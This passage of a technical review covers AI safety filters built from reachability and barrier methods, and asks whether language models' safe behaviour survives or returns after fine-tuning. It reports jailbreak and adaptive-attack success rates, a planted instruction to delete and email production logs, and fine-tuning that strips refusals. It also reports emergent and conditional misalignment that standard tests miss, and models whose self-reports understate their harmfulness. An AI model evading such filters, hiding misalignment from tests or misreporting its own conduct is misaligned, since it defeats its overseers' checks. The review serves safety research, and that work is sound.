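The method starts with a *failure margin* ℓ, which measures how far the current state of the world is from failure, such as the metres to the nearest obstacle or the dollars left in a budget. It is negative once failure has happened. Pandya and colleagues define it on outcomes rather than on the agent's text, because an agent can empty a bank account with text that sounds harmless.

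A warning based only on the margin comes too late. Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 40 metres to stop. At 30 metres from the wall, the margin still looks large, but the crash is already unavoidable.

The *safety value function* V corrects for this:

V(z) = max over policies of [ min over all future t of ℓ(s(t)) ].

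Here z is the agent's internal representation of what it has observed, and s(t) is the true state of the world at time t. Each policy has a smallest margin that it ever reaches, and V is the largest of these across all policies. For the car, V is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, so it is 20 metres when the car is 60 metres from the wall and −10 metres when it is 30 metres away.

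The states where V is at least zero form the largest safe set, Ω*. From any of them, some policy avoids failure forever. A related function, Q(z, a), gives the smallest future margin if the agent takes action a now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The filter uses Q as its monitor, and its fallback policy picks the action with the highest Q. In the ideal case, the filter intervenes only when the agent's own action would make failure unavoidable.

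### What "recovery" means here

The recovery in the title happens before failure. A state in Ω* hasn't failed yet, and from any state outside it, every policy eventually fails. The filter therefore has to keep the agent inside Ω*, so the claim is mainly about staying in that set rather than returning to it. V is the lowest margin ever reached, so nothing that happens after a failure can improve it. An agent that overdraws an account and repays it the next day scores no better than one that never repays.

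*SafetyDrift* (2026) gives some evidence about where such sets end for software agents. It models their runs as a Markov chain, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. All the agents in its experiments eventually committed a safety violation if left unsupervised. Some types of task had a sharp point of no return, after which a filter would act too late, and others had none.

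The driving tests below use a variant of V that also requires the agent to reach a goal without failing on the way. If the goal were the safe set S, this kind of filter would come closer to a basin guarantee, because it would have to return the agent to S from outside.

### What averaging, discounting and learning lose

To compute V, Pandya and colleagues use an equation that links the present value to the next one:

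V(z) = max over a of min{ ℓ(s₊), E[V(z₊)] }.

The plus signs mark the next state, and E is an average over what might happen. The average weakens the guarantee, because a positive score neither rules out failure nor limits its probability. Suppose an action leads to a value of 2 with 90 percent probability and to −5 otherwise. The average is 1.3, so the monitor accepts the action despite a 10 percent chance of unavoidable failure. If the bad outcome is −20 instead, the average is −0.2 and the monitor rejects the action, although the chance of failure is the same. A worst-case version would replace the average with the lowest possible value.

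Repeatedly applying this equation also need not converge to a single answer, so standard reinforcement learning can't use it directly. The researchers train on a discounted version instead:

Q(z, a) = (1 − γ) ℓ(s₊) + γ min{ ℓ(s₊), max over a₊ of Q(z₊, a₊) }.

With γ = 0.99, each update shrinks the gap between any two estimates by at least 1 percent, so training has a single solution. But discounting also makes distant failures count for less. If the margin stays at 1 for n steps and then falls to −1, Q is 1 − 2 × 0.99ⁿ. This is positive once n reaches 69, so the monitor approves an action that leads to certain failure 69 steps later. Fewer safe steps are needed to hide a shallow failure. If the margin is 2 and then falls to −0.1, five are enough. In the driving variant, discounting instead makes the monitor more cautious, because the first term is negative until the car reaches its goal.

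A neural network then has to approximate Q. In robotics this can work well. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) learned a value function from camera images in a problem small enough to solve exactly, and the resulting monitor separated safe from unsafe states almost as accurately as one trained on the true state. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) identifies two weaknesses of such filters. If the margin comes from a classifier that only separates failure from non-failure, the value function can't rank actions by safety until just before failure. The network also learns mostly from the safety policy's cautious behaviour, so its estimates are poor for the agent's less cautious actions.

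### Driving, shopping and giving advice

Pandya and colleagues' filter, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. In the first test, it reads a text description of a simulated road with two obstacles and chooses at each step whether to steer a car left, right or straight. The car moves at constant speed, so it cannot stop. Each controller in the table steered at every step.

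| Controller | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same training, but with the car's exact position and heading | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a judge model's ratings of single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.3% | 72.5% |

The general-purpose models were not trained on this task, and current models may do much better. The more informative comparison is with the controller trained on ratings of single actions, which lacked information about later consequences.

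ReGuard's monitor flagged only 56 percent of the proposed actions after which its own fallback went on to fail. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the monitor overestimates the fallback's ability to recover. The likely cause is error in the learned network, since discounting makes the driving monitor more cautious and so can't explain the overestimate.

The researchers then let ReGuard intervene only when its monitor detected danger. It gave the highest success rate with all three language models tested as drivers, which differed in size. A monitor based on Llama Guard, trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused to act. Adding a fallback barely improved its success rate because the monitor handed over control too late. This was true even of a fallback policy that reached the goal 82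 percent of the time when it steered throughout.

In the second test, an agent can remove up to five items from a shopping cart to bring it under a $50 budget before checkout. This is the only one of the three tests that involves returning to a safe region, because a cart can start over budget. If failure counts only at checkout, the recovery region is the set of carts that would fall under $50 with their five most expensive items removed. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the model it was built from. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any special training. Eight carts are too few for a good estimate of how often return would fail.

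A fallback policy is much weaker when a person has to carry it out. In the third test, Llama 3.1 8B plays a human driver, and ReGuard can influence the car only by giving the driver a sentence of advice. ReGuard already has the correct manoeuvre, so the test measures how well it persuades the driver. A stubborn version of the driver does the opposite of what it hears unless the advice sounds urgent. ReGuard raised the success rate from 45 to 64 percent with the ordinary driver and from 26 to 42 percent with the stubborn one, which still crashed or left the road in 57 percent of runs.

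### Steering away from unsafe text

The same mathematics can apply to the text a model generates. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, treat each new token (a word or part of a word) as one time step. The state is the model's activation at layer 20 for the latest token. They assume that the model always picks its most likely next token, so the present state determines the rest of the response.

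Their method, BRT-Align, is named after the *backward reachable tube*, the set of states from which a system will enter a failure set within a given time. Formally, the tube includes only states from which no correction can prevent failure, like the states outside Ω*. Karnik and Bansal instead compute a larger tube of states from which the model would produce unsafe text if nobody intervened. A correction may still prevent failure from some of these states, so steering is worth trying. But the value function was trained on undisturbed text, so it doesn't establish that any particular correction will work.

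The filter uses a small network to estimate the value of each state as the model writes. While the value stays above a threshold, the filter does nothing. If the value falls below the threshold, the filter samples small changes to the activation, up to a fixed size, and applies the one with the highest estimated value.

The failure margin comes from a classifier for offensive language, trained on about 58 million tweets. Karnik and Bansal tested the method on prompts that led to offensive responses without steering. The table shows the share of responses that became inoffensive under this method and two earlier steering methods.

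| Model | SaP | RE-Control | BRT-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 12% | 33% | 85% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Ministral 8B | 22% | 38% | 69% |
| Falcon 7B | 30% | 17% | 54% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 40% | 67% |

The same classifier supplied the training signal and scored the results, so these figures show success on the proxy measure. Text can also become inoffensive by becoming irrelevant. In one published example, steering replaced a passage about sexual violence with a question about how it would feel to be a snowstorm. Similarity between prompt and response fell for most models. On Ministral, it was 0.55 with SaP and 0.42 with BRT-Align. These models already give inoffensive responses to most prompts, so a random change of the same size as the steering change might also remove some offensive text, and would be a useful comparison.

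As a monitor for Llama 2 7B, BRT-Align flagged 98 percent of unsafe responses but also 25 percent of safe ones. About 14 percent of that model's responses on the main test set were unsafe, so at those rates roughly six in ten flags would be false alarms. Karnik and Bansal report that the warning comes 7 to 10 tokens ahead on average. However, the averages they list for each model, between 7 and 12, are the position of the first flagged token in the response. The flag therefore comes early, but these averages don't measure how far it precedes the offensive words.

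### A learned barrier in the hidden states

In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) learn a barrier function instead of a value function. Their method, BarrierSteer, collects a model's activations (its *hidden states*) while the model writes safe and unsafe responses. It then trains a network b to be positive on activations from safe responses and negative on those from unsafe ones. Labels apply to whole responses, so every token of a harmful response counts as unsafe, even if the opening is harmless.

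As the model writes, its hidden state moves from h(t−1) to h(t). If the barrier is violated, BarrierSteer replaces this move with the closest move u that satisfies

∇b(h(t)) · u + α b(h(t)) ≥ 0.

The first term is the rate at which the move changes b. If b is −1, the move has to raise b at a rate of at least α. A formula gives the correction directly, so it takes about 2.4 milliseconds per token. SaP searches for a correction step by step, which takes 140 milliseconds or more per token.

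Tran and colleagues prove that, under a local approximation of how hidden states move, a state inside the learned safe set stays there and a state outside it approaches the set exponentially. The guaranteed approach is slow at α = 0.01, the setting used for the main results, where the violation takes about 69 tokens to halve. Exponential approach also doesn't guarantee that the state ever reaches the set, so the theorem gives no return time. Aiming for a slightly positive value of b would fix this, because b would cross zero on the way, but the experiments aim for zero. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not bring the state into the safe set.

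The measured results are much stronger than the theorem. The first two columns of figures give the average success rate of nine standard jailbreak methods on harmful requests that were not in the training data. The last two give the success rate of an adaptive attack, which searches for prompts that defeat the protected model.

| Model | Standard attacks, unprotected | With BarrierSteer | Adaptive attack, unprotected | With BarrierSteer |
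|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
| Ministral 8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama 2 7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

The direction of the correction matters. When the researchers used the learned barrier on Gemma only to decide when to apply a fixed push, standard attacks still succeeded 12.5 to 18 percent of the time. Barriers for different harms can also be combined. With Qwen2, a barrier trained on one of 14 categories of harm cut harmful responses across all categories from 23 to 5 percent on average, and combining all 14 barriers cut them to 0.9 percent.

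Stronger steering makes the model less useful. On Qwen2, raising the steering strength α from 0.01 to 1 reduced the adaptive attack's success rate from 25 to 3 percent. But refusals of harmless prompts rose from 29 to 77 percent, and the score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56 to 38 percent. Tran and colleagues describe performance at α = 0.01 as close to the original models'. This is true of most of their scores, but Qwen2's score on school mathematics fell from 25 to 13 percent and was no better at α = 0.001.

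### What the hidden state leaves out

Tran and colleagues state that BarrierSteer offers no worst-case guarantee, for two reasons. First, safety data are finite, while the range of possible texts and hidden states is enormous, so a learned barrier can't certify every path. Second, a hidden state that looks safe can still lead to an unsafe sentence, because the barrier acts at layer 20, and the later layers and the choice of words also affect what the text means.

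More data would help with the first problem but not necessarily with the second. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) shows why with a simulated ball in a maze. A planner steers the ball using an internal representation of camera images and of the ball's position and speed. The researchers put a block at a random place in the maze and trained a filter on that representation. They then built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was safe in one and caused a collision in the other.

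The filter made the same decision for both scenes in all 600 pairs. The block was visible in the images but missing from the planner's representation. If two situations have the same internal representation, no filter that reads only that representation can tell them apart, however well trained.

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on one type of hazard. Mootz and colleagues set the filter's threshold so that it would accept about 2 percent of hazardous actions. It accepted 1.8 percent overall, but 15 percent of the hazards caused by the block. It also refused 30 percent of safe actions. A separate network that learned its representation from safety labels alone distinguished 86 percent of the pairs. With this representation, the filter accepted 3 percent of the block hazards and refused 16 percent of safe actions.

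A second network can recover information that the first one discarded, but not information missing from the input. For a chatbot, the missing information may include the user's purpose. If a chemistry teacher and a poisoner type the same question, a barrier in the hidden states cannot distinguish between them.

### A filter with a certificate

A proof is possible if engineers can define harm more narrowly. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) describes an agent's situation by a few yes/no facts, such as whether it has permission to write files and whether someone has confirmed the change. The method uses logs of earlier runs to estimate how likely each outcome is after each action in each situation, with a confidence range around each estimate. It then computes the highest chance of harm that any agent could cause under any probabilities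 in those ranges, and forbids actions until that chance is below a chosen limit. The certificate covers every agent restricted in this way, so a developer can replace the model without repeating the calculation.

Baheri and Wei tested one filter on a small grid where the true probabilities were known. Its certified risk was at most 7.2 percent, and its true worst-case risk was 0.9 percent. They also tested seven agents, six of them based on language models, on a simulated file system. About a quarter of the runs included a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. Without the filter, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model caused harm in 31 of 39 such runs. With the filter, none of the seven agents caused harm in 1,050 runs, and the Qwen model completed its proper task as often as it did without the filter.

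The proof assumes that the chosen facts capture everything that affects what happens next, that harm is permanent, that stopping is always possible and safe, and that the environment responds to every agent in the same way. A moving car violates the assumption about stopping, and a tutoring conversation probably violates the one about the chosen facts. Because the model treats harm as permanent, the certificate covers only staying safe, not returning to safety after harm.

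### Using a filter without a proof

Where no certificate is available, the usual alternatives also lack proof. Pandya and colleagues point out that guardrails that flag and block offer no formal guarantee or way to recover. Ramnauth and colleagues draw on practical experience with Grounded Observer, a framework they have used for small talk, autism therapy at home and calming pupils in schools. A second model checks each proposed reply against written constraints, and can block it, request a new one or redirect the conversation. They concede that this gives no absolute guarantee, but the constraints are separate from the model, so people can inspect and change them without retraining it.

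This is a good argument for adding a filter to a system that will run anyway, but a weaker one for giving an agent riskier work because it has a filter. Developers can calibrate a filter on held-out cases, as Mootz and colleagues did, but the resulting error rate applies only to similar cases. Their calibration used random actions, and they leave extending it to actions chosen by a planner for future work. An attacker looks for cases that the calibration missed. Tran and colleagues warn that low attack success rates can create a false sense of security. In their tests on Gemma, all nine standard attacks failed against the protected model, but the adaptive attack still succeeded about half the time.

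## Does a model's safe behaviour come back after fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, whereas a filter only corrects what the model does. Here, the state is therefore the weights, the perturbation is a round of fine-tuning, and the safe set S contains all weights with which the model behaves acceptably. The weights don't change between updates, so if fine-tuning pushes a model out of S, it stays out until someone trains it again. Whether it then returns depends on how that training changes the weights.

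Even a small, well-intentioned round of fine-tuning can undo a model's safe behaviour. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training, after which it complied with none of the harmful requests in a standard test. After they fine-tuned it on 100 ordinary, harmless instruction-following examples, it complied with 86 percent of those requests.

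### How far the weights can move

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, introduced a way to measure how much change a model tolerates. They add a random vector to the weights and multiply it by a number α, scaled so that at α = 1 the push to each layer is as large as the layer itself. For each α they record the attack success rate A(α), the percentage of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. In all four open-weight models they tested, A stayed almost flat for small α and then jumped. They called the flat region a safety basin, and they summarise it with a score:

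VISAGE = average of 100 − A(α), for α spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5.

They average this over three random directions. A model that refused everything throughout the range would score 100. Read literally, the formula also leaves out any point where every attack succeeds, so it would mainly measure the basin's depth rather than its width. Peng and colleagues describe the score as an average depth and suggest measuring width separately.

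LLaMA2 7B scored 85.3 and Vicuna 7B scored 73.3. After fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, the attack success rate on 520 requests rose from 0.2 to 85 percent for LLaMA2 and from 2.5 to 89 percent for Vicuna. The scores ranked the two models correctly, but even the higher-scoring model lost almost all of its safe behaviour. The score also depends on the system prompt: removing the default one from one version of Mistral 7B cut its score from 74 to 21 with the weights unchanged.

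*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines the safety basin as all the weights whose attack success rate is below a threshold and which connect to the original model through other such weights. This definition specifies which weights are in the basin but not how weights move, like the interval from −2 to 2 in the worked example without the correction. It therefore gives no reason to expect a displaced model to return, unlike a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the bottom.

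The definition also makes it almost automatically true that fine-tuning preserves safety as long as it stays within the basin. The useful question is whether a width measured in advance predicts when a particular round of fine-tuning will leave the basin.

Fine-tuning can also shrink the basin. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,000 harmless examples picked at random, and its VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0. The attack success rate rose only from 2 to 13 percent, so the model still looked fairly safe, but it could tolerate less change in the next update.

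### Random directions and the worst one

Random perturbations make a model look much more robust than it is. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, compared three kinds of direction at matched lengths. Along random directions, models kept their scores on safety, mathematics, coding and general knowledge up to a certain distance, then lost them abruptly. Larger models had wider basins. Along the worst direction, found by optimisation, every score collapsed at the smallest distance tested.

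The paper's strongest claim about random directions is that, with 99 percent confidence, more than 90 percent of them leave Qwen 2.5 7B's safety intact when the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01. This requires less evidence than it might seem, since testing 44 random directions without a failure would be enough to support it. The result also may not apply to fine-tuning, which doesn't move the weights in a random direction.

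A model can stay safe after a large random change to its weights but become unsafe after a much smaller change from training. Suppose, as a simplified case, that a model with 7 billion weights becomes unsafe once the weights move a distance of 1 along one particular direction. A random change is spread across all 7 billion dimensions, so typically only about one part in 84,000 (the square root of 7 billion) of its length falls along that direction. A random change of length 1,000 would therefore move the weights only about 0.012 along it and leave the model safe, while a training run that heads straight in that direction would make the model unsafe after a distance of 1.

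Real fine-tuning falls between the two extremes. When Chen and colleagues moved Qwen's weights towards the developer's long-context version, the landscape looked much like the landscape along a random direction. The basin was narrower when they moved the weights towards a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a common set of harmless instructions. When they moved the weights in the direction produced by ten steps of training on harmful examples, the model quickly lost its safe behaviour but kept its mathematics and coding abilities.

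They also prove that the size of the random basin limits the damage from any fine-tuning, even in the worst case, for a smoothed version of the model, whose behaviour is averaged over random noise in the weights. Under the usual bound of this type, if the smoothed model is safe with probability p, it is still safe with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) after any shift of length r, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.99 and r = σ, this gives 91 percent. But r is the length of the whole change to the weights, so with σ = 0.01 the shift in this example has a length of only 0.01, while the noise has a total length of about 840. The guarantee therefore covers only a tiny update, and it too concerns how much change the model can tolerate, not whether safe behaviour returns after it is lost.

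### Short moves with large effects

A disturbance limit W needs a unit, and for weights the obvious unit, distance, is a poor one. For a small change Δ in the weights, the change in the model's output probabilities is approximately

divergence ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which records how sensitive the outputs are to each combination of weights. If λ is the largest eigenvalue of F, a step of length r can change the outputs by as much as ½λr². Two updates of the same length can therefore differ enormously in what they do to behaviour.

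Guo and colleagues estimated λ, which they call sharpness, separately for refusals and for answers to science questions. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples, sharpness in one part of the last layer rose 11-fold for refusals, compared with 1.2-fold for science answers. By the formula, this is like making each later step 3.3 times longer for refusals. They conclude that the model still recognises harmful requests, but that fine-tuning has disrupted a narrow late pathway from recognition to refusal.

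The explanation is plausible, but part of the evidence is weaker than it looks. Safety training had made the model about 100 times less sharp, and it still broke, so sharpness measured after the damage can't explain the first harmful updates. Some of the flattening may also reflect confidence, because a model that is almost certain to refuse has small gradients on its refusals whatever its structure. In another test, copying the last layer's activations from the safe model into the broken one restored 97 percent of the preference for refusing. But the last layer's output almost fully determines the first word of the reply, so this would happen wherever the damage was in the network.

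Better evidence comes from a test that doesn't rely on internal measurements. When the broken model was forced to start its reply with an apology, the attack success rate fell from 86 to 35 percent. In a model with more safety training, it fell from 60 to 2 percent. Much of what enables the model to refuse therefore seems to remain.

How sharp the basin's edge looks also depends partly on the choice of score. If the probability of refusal falls gradually from 90 to 40 percent, a test that records only the model's most likely reply shows no change until the probability reaches 50 percent, and then shows complete failure. Chen and colleagues confirm that the edge appears on pass-or-fail benchmarks, while scores based on likelihood change smoothly. They argue that thresholds don't fully explain the edge, because inside the basin the model often writes quite different sentences and still reaches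 the right answer. Either way, a developer who tracks only pass rates gets little warning before the model fails.

### Where further training leads

Frozen weights do not change on their own, but further training may be more likely to move them in some directions than others. Several researchers argue that it tends to undo the most recent training before it.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive this from the training rule. Let A be the probability that the model gives an acceptable response. In the simplest case, with one-word responses and no interaction between them, a training step changes A in proportion to

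A(1 − A) × [drive − A·c₊ + (1 − A)·c₋].

The drive is how strongly the new data favour acceptable responses over unacceptable ones. The other two terms are the *rebound*. c₊ is the sum of squared probabilities among the acceptable responses, so it is close to 1 if the model nearly always gives the same one and close to 0 if it spreads its probability over many. c₋ is the same sum for the unacceptable responses.

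Suppose a model has learned to refuse with one fixed sentence, so c₊ is 0.9, while its unsafe answers vary, so c₋ is 0.1. The rebound is then negative whenever A is above 10 percent. If the refusals vary as much as the unsafe answers, the rebound is negative only when A is above 50 percent. A model trained on uniform refusals should therefore lose them faster than one trained on varied refusals.

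The rebound is only one part of the training signal, and where the model goes also depends on the data. The rebound alone is therefore not the restoring force that a basin guarantee needs. If we train the model on its own responses, the drive is A·c₊ − (1 − A)·c₋, which cancels the rebound exactly, so the model does not change on average.

Huang and colleagues trained two small base models first on safe responses and then on unsafe ones. Safety quickly fell back to its starting level, however long the first stage had lasted. The same happened in reverse when they trained models to misbehave and then trained them on harmless data. Some reversal was inevitable, since the second stage taught the opposite of the first. A fairer test used Alpaca, a dataset unrelated to safety, for the second stage. Models with uniform refusals lost them faster, as predicted. However, all the models had been trained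 on Alpaca before the experiment began, so even this stage returned them to data they had already seen.

Their most useful result is that two models with the same safety score can be in different states and respond differently to the same further training. They trained models in one direction, reversed the training until the score returned to its original level, and then repeated the first stage. The longer the first stage had been, the faster the models relearned the behaviour. This helps a developer who is restoring safe behaviour, but it also means that a once-misaligned model that has since passed its tests may need only a few bad examples to relapse.

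*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) tests directly for a pull back towards a model's earlier behaviour. It proposes that a long early phase of training sets the model's dominant behaviour, and that later phases such as safety training are shallow departures from it. The study uses the training history to define a *reversion direction*, which points from the later model back towards the earlier behaviour. It then compares this direction with the drift in the model's internal representations during harmless fine-tuning, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

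The similarity between the drift and the reversion direction was 0.43 after the first update, reached 0.65 by step 20, and was still 0.65 at step 100. Squaring the similarity gives the share of the squared drift that lies along this direction, which rose from 18 to 42 percent by step 20. All 24 measurements were above the 99th percentile for random directions. When the researchers blocked movement along the reversion direction, the similarity ended at −0.21 and harmful responses fell from 19 to 8.5 percent, with little loss in task performance.

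The blocking experiment matters most here because it shows that the direction contributes to the harm rather than merely accompanying it. Blocking the direction still leaves nearly half of the harm in place, so other directions must contribute too. The figures measure activations and can't be converted into how far the weights move.

### Why the pull may lead away from safety

A pull towards earlier behaviour helps safety only if the earlier behaviour was safe. Developers first train language models on general text (pre-training), then add safety training with orders of magnitude less data. Bach and colleagues build on an account called *elasticity*, in which each body of training data creates resistance to changes in the model, in proportion to the size of that data. Models rarely learn to refuse anything from pre-training, so on this account the strongest pull is out of S, towards the behaviour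 they had before safety training.

Their measurements partly support it. They fine-tuned some models on the harmless examples that produced the largest gradients, and others on more typical examples. The first group ended closer to the pre-trained model, further from the aligned one, and less safe. But the size of the effect varied. Qwen ended up nearer to its pre-trained version (a divergence of 0.14, against 0.25 from the aligned one), while Llama stayed much nearer to its aligned version (0.14, against 0.51 from the pre-trained one).

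If pre-training determines the behaviour a model returns to after fine-tuning, changing pre-training might change that behaviour. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying only what the training text contained about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option.

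| Text about AI in pre-training | Misaligned choices before post-training |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% |

The extra documents made up only about 1 percent of the text. After identical post-training and a prompt asking for a helpful, harmless and honest assistant, the last model still chose badly 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the first. This is encouraging, because reverting towards its pretrained behaviour would do much less damage in the last model. However, after post-training, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AI behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text, possibly because post-training works better on behaviour a model has clearly learned.

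### Misaligning a model and training it back

Some of the best data on whether safe behaviour returns come from experiments on *emergent misalignment*, in which narrow fine-tuning makes a model harmful in unrelated areas. For example, after GPT-4o was fine-tuned on 6,000 coding answers with hidden security flaws, it praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Researchers can create this kind of perturbation on purpose and then measure the recovery.

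*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) traces the effect to directions in the model's activations that represent characters from its pre-training text, above all a "toxic persona". Fine-tuning on bad code makes such a character more active, because a malicious character would plausibly write bad code, and the character's other behaviour then appears too. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models and linked them to web documents about villains and domination. Pushing activations along single features returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment, but this is an external correction, like activation capping.

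Wang and colleagues then retrained the misaligned GPT-4o. Using 35 small training steps on about 120 examples of secure code cut misaligned answers to 0.1 percent, a single ambiguous case. Retraining on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, left 0.5 percent of answers misaligned. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours were still above their original level after 180 steps. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely than the one retrained on code to write insecure code, the behaviour that had caused the wider misalignment.

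Recovery looks much less complete in Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They misaligned three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training them on 800 wrong trivia answers or 6,000 pieces of insecure code, then retrained each on the same number of correct examples. The original models averaged 0.07 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1.

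| Model and data | After misalignment | After realignment |
|---|---|---|
| Full GPT-4.1, trivia | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Mini and nano, trivia (average) | about 0.67 | about 0.56 |
| Nano, code | 0.21 | 0.23 |

The trivia pushed the largest model furthest, and that model also recovered most. It is too early to conclude that size helps recovery, because there were only three models and nano's correction may have been too weak. Its learning-rate multiplier was one-twentieth of the others'. Comparing full with mini avoids this problem, but that is only one pair of models.

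The gap between these results and the 0.1 percent for GPT-4o comes partly from the scoring. Vaugrante and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt and kept only the most harmful, which exposes rare failures that an average hides. They also asked the models about themselves. After realignment, the trivia models' stated intentions were almost harmless, at 0.09, but their actual harmfulness averaged 0.43, so a model's own account would have been a poor test of whether it had returned to safe behaviour.

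Standard tests can also miss misaligned behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good assistant behaviour. It looked almost fully recovered on the standard questions. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure-code training data, misaligned answers were about ten times as common. They were still rare, at 0.41 percent, but the original model gave none. When GPT-4o was instead fine-tuned in a single round on a mix of good data and 20 percent insecure code, it gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 percent of the time on the standard test and 22 percent of the time with the coding prompt.

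### Return by retraining and return unaided

A model can start refusing harmful requests again after training on very little safety data. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, ten safety examples undid the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 undid the damage from 5,000. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) needed only one in *Safety at One Shot*. They carefully selected a refusal to explain how to bypass security checks and trained on it for ten passes. The table shows attack success rates when the damage came from 100 harmful examples.

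| Model | Original | After harmful fine-tuning | After one safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6% | 98.5% | 16.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 12.1% | 98.8% | 10.0% |

When Zhang and colleagues repaired models fine-tuned for useful tasks, performance on those tasks barely changed, so the models hadn't started refusing everything. They attribute the speed of the repair to the geometry of the updates. The safety gradient lies mostly in a few directions, which are nearly opposite to the harmful directions. *LSSF* (2026) uses a similar structure to restore safety by arithmetic on the weights, without retraining.

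In terms of a basin guarantee, these repairs are the work of a strong controller with a short return time. They depend on more than the model, because someone has to notice the problem, choose the data and run the update. Small updates can also do damage, since ten harmful examples can break a model that one good example repairs. We would expect this if little holds the weights in place.

The closest thing to an unaided return is recovery during training unrelated to safety. Misaligned models improved when trained on health advice, and Dubiński and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the examples of good assistant behaviour with Alpaca. But training on Alpaca also destroyed refusals in Llama. The models differ, but one simple explanation for both results is that ordinary instruction data teach a model to answer the question helpfully. This moves a malicious model back towards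 normal behaviour and a cautious one towards answering requests it should refuse. The same training would therefore move a model into S if S means "doesn't volunteer harm", but out of S if S means "refuses harmful requests".

A developer who relies on retraining therefore has to measure the return time from when the model leaves S, including the time before anyone notices. Thirty-five training steps take minutes, but a model that misbehaves only on prompts resembling its old training data could pass the standard tests for months.

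## Can many successive updates be kept inside a safe region?

If a test reveals that one round of fine-tuning has made a model unsafe, developers can often retrain it to behave safely again. But deployed systems change many times, and developers often use the same tests to approve every change. Here each step is one update. The state is everything an update can alter, which means the weights and, in agents that keep learning after deployment, stored memories, prompts and tools. Parts of this state that the tests don't measure may drift unnoticed.

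### The Alignment Drift Hypothesis

*Will AI systems drift into misalignment?* (Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal, November 2025) proposes the *Alignment Drift Hypothesis*. It holds that an AI system that starts out aligned (acting as its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough modifications. This would happen even if developers select each modification for alignment, as long as their measures of alignment are fixed and unreliable.

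The argument starts from an analogy with heat. A warm pot in a cold room is a specific arrangement of molecules, and their random motion destroys it. Alignment is also a specific arrangement, so random changes to weights or memories should tend to destroy it too. A burner can keep the pot warm only until the fuel runs out, and selection using a fixed test may also work only for a limited time. When researchers train a language model against a fixed reward model (a network that scores its answers), they have to stop early because the language model eventually learns to give answers that score well without being good. Clymer and colleagues suggest that drift acts like a small, steady pressure towards misalignment, which would in the same way produce misaligned systems that pass a fixed test.

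They also raise an objection to their own argument. Developers correct the misalignment they can see, so a drifting system has to become misaligned in a way that stays hidden, and that is a very specific arrangement too. The hypothesis therefore needs a reason why drift would go one way and not the other. The "counting argument" offers one, based on three claims:

1. Far more settings of the weights give hidden misalignment than give alignment.
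2. Training can move from the aligned settings to the misaligned ones without a loss of performance on the way.
3. After many steps, a system is more likely to end up in the larger region, wherever it started.

Clymer and colleagues knew of no tests of these claims, and they consider the hypothesis "probably false" for current agents. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, had no training in honesty or harmlessness, yet its written reasoning looks mostly benign. Most known misalignment also resembles characters from the training text or behaviour that training rewarded, rather than goals that a model reached by chance.

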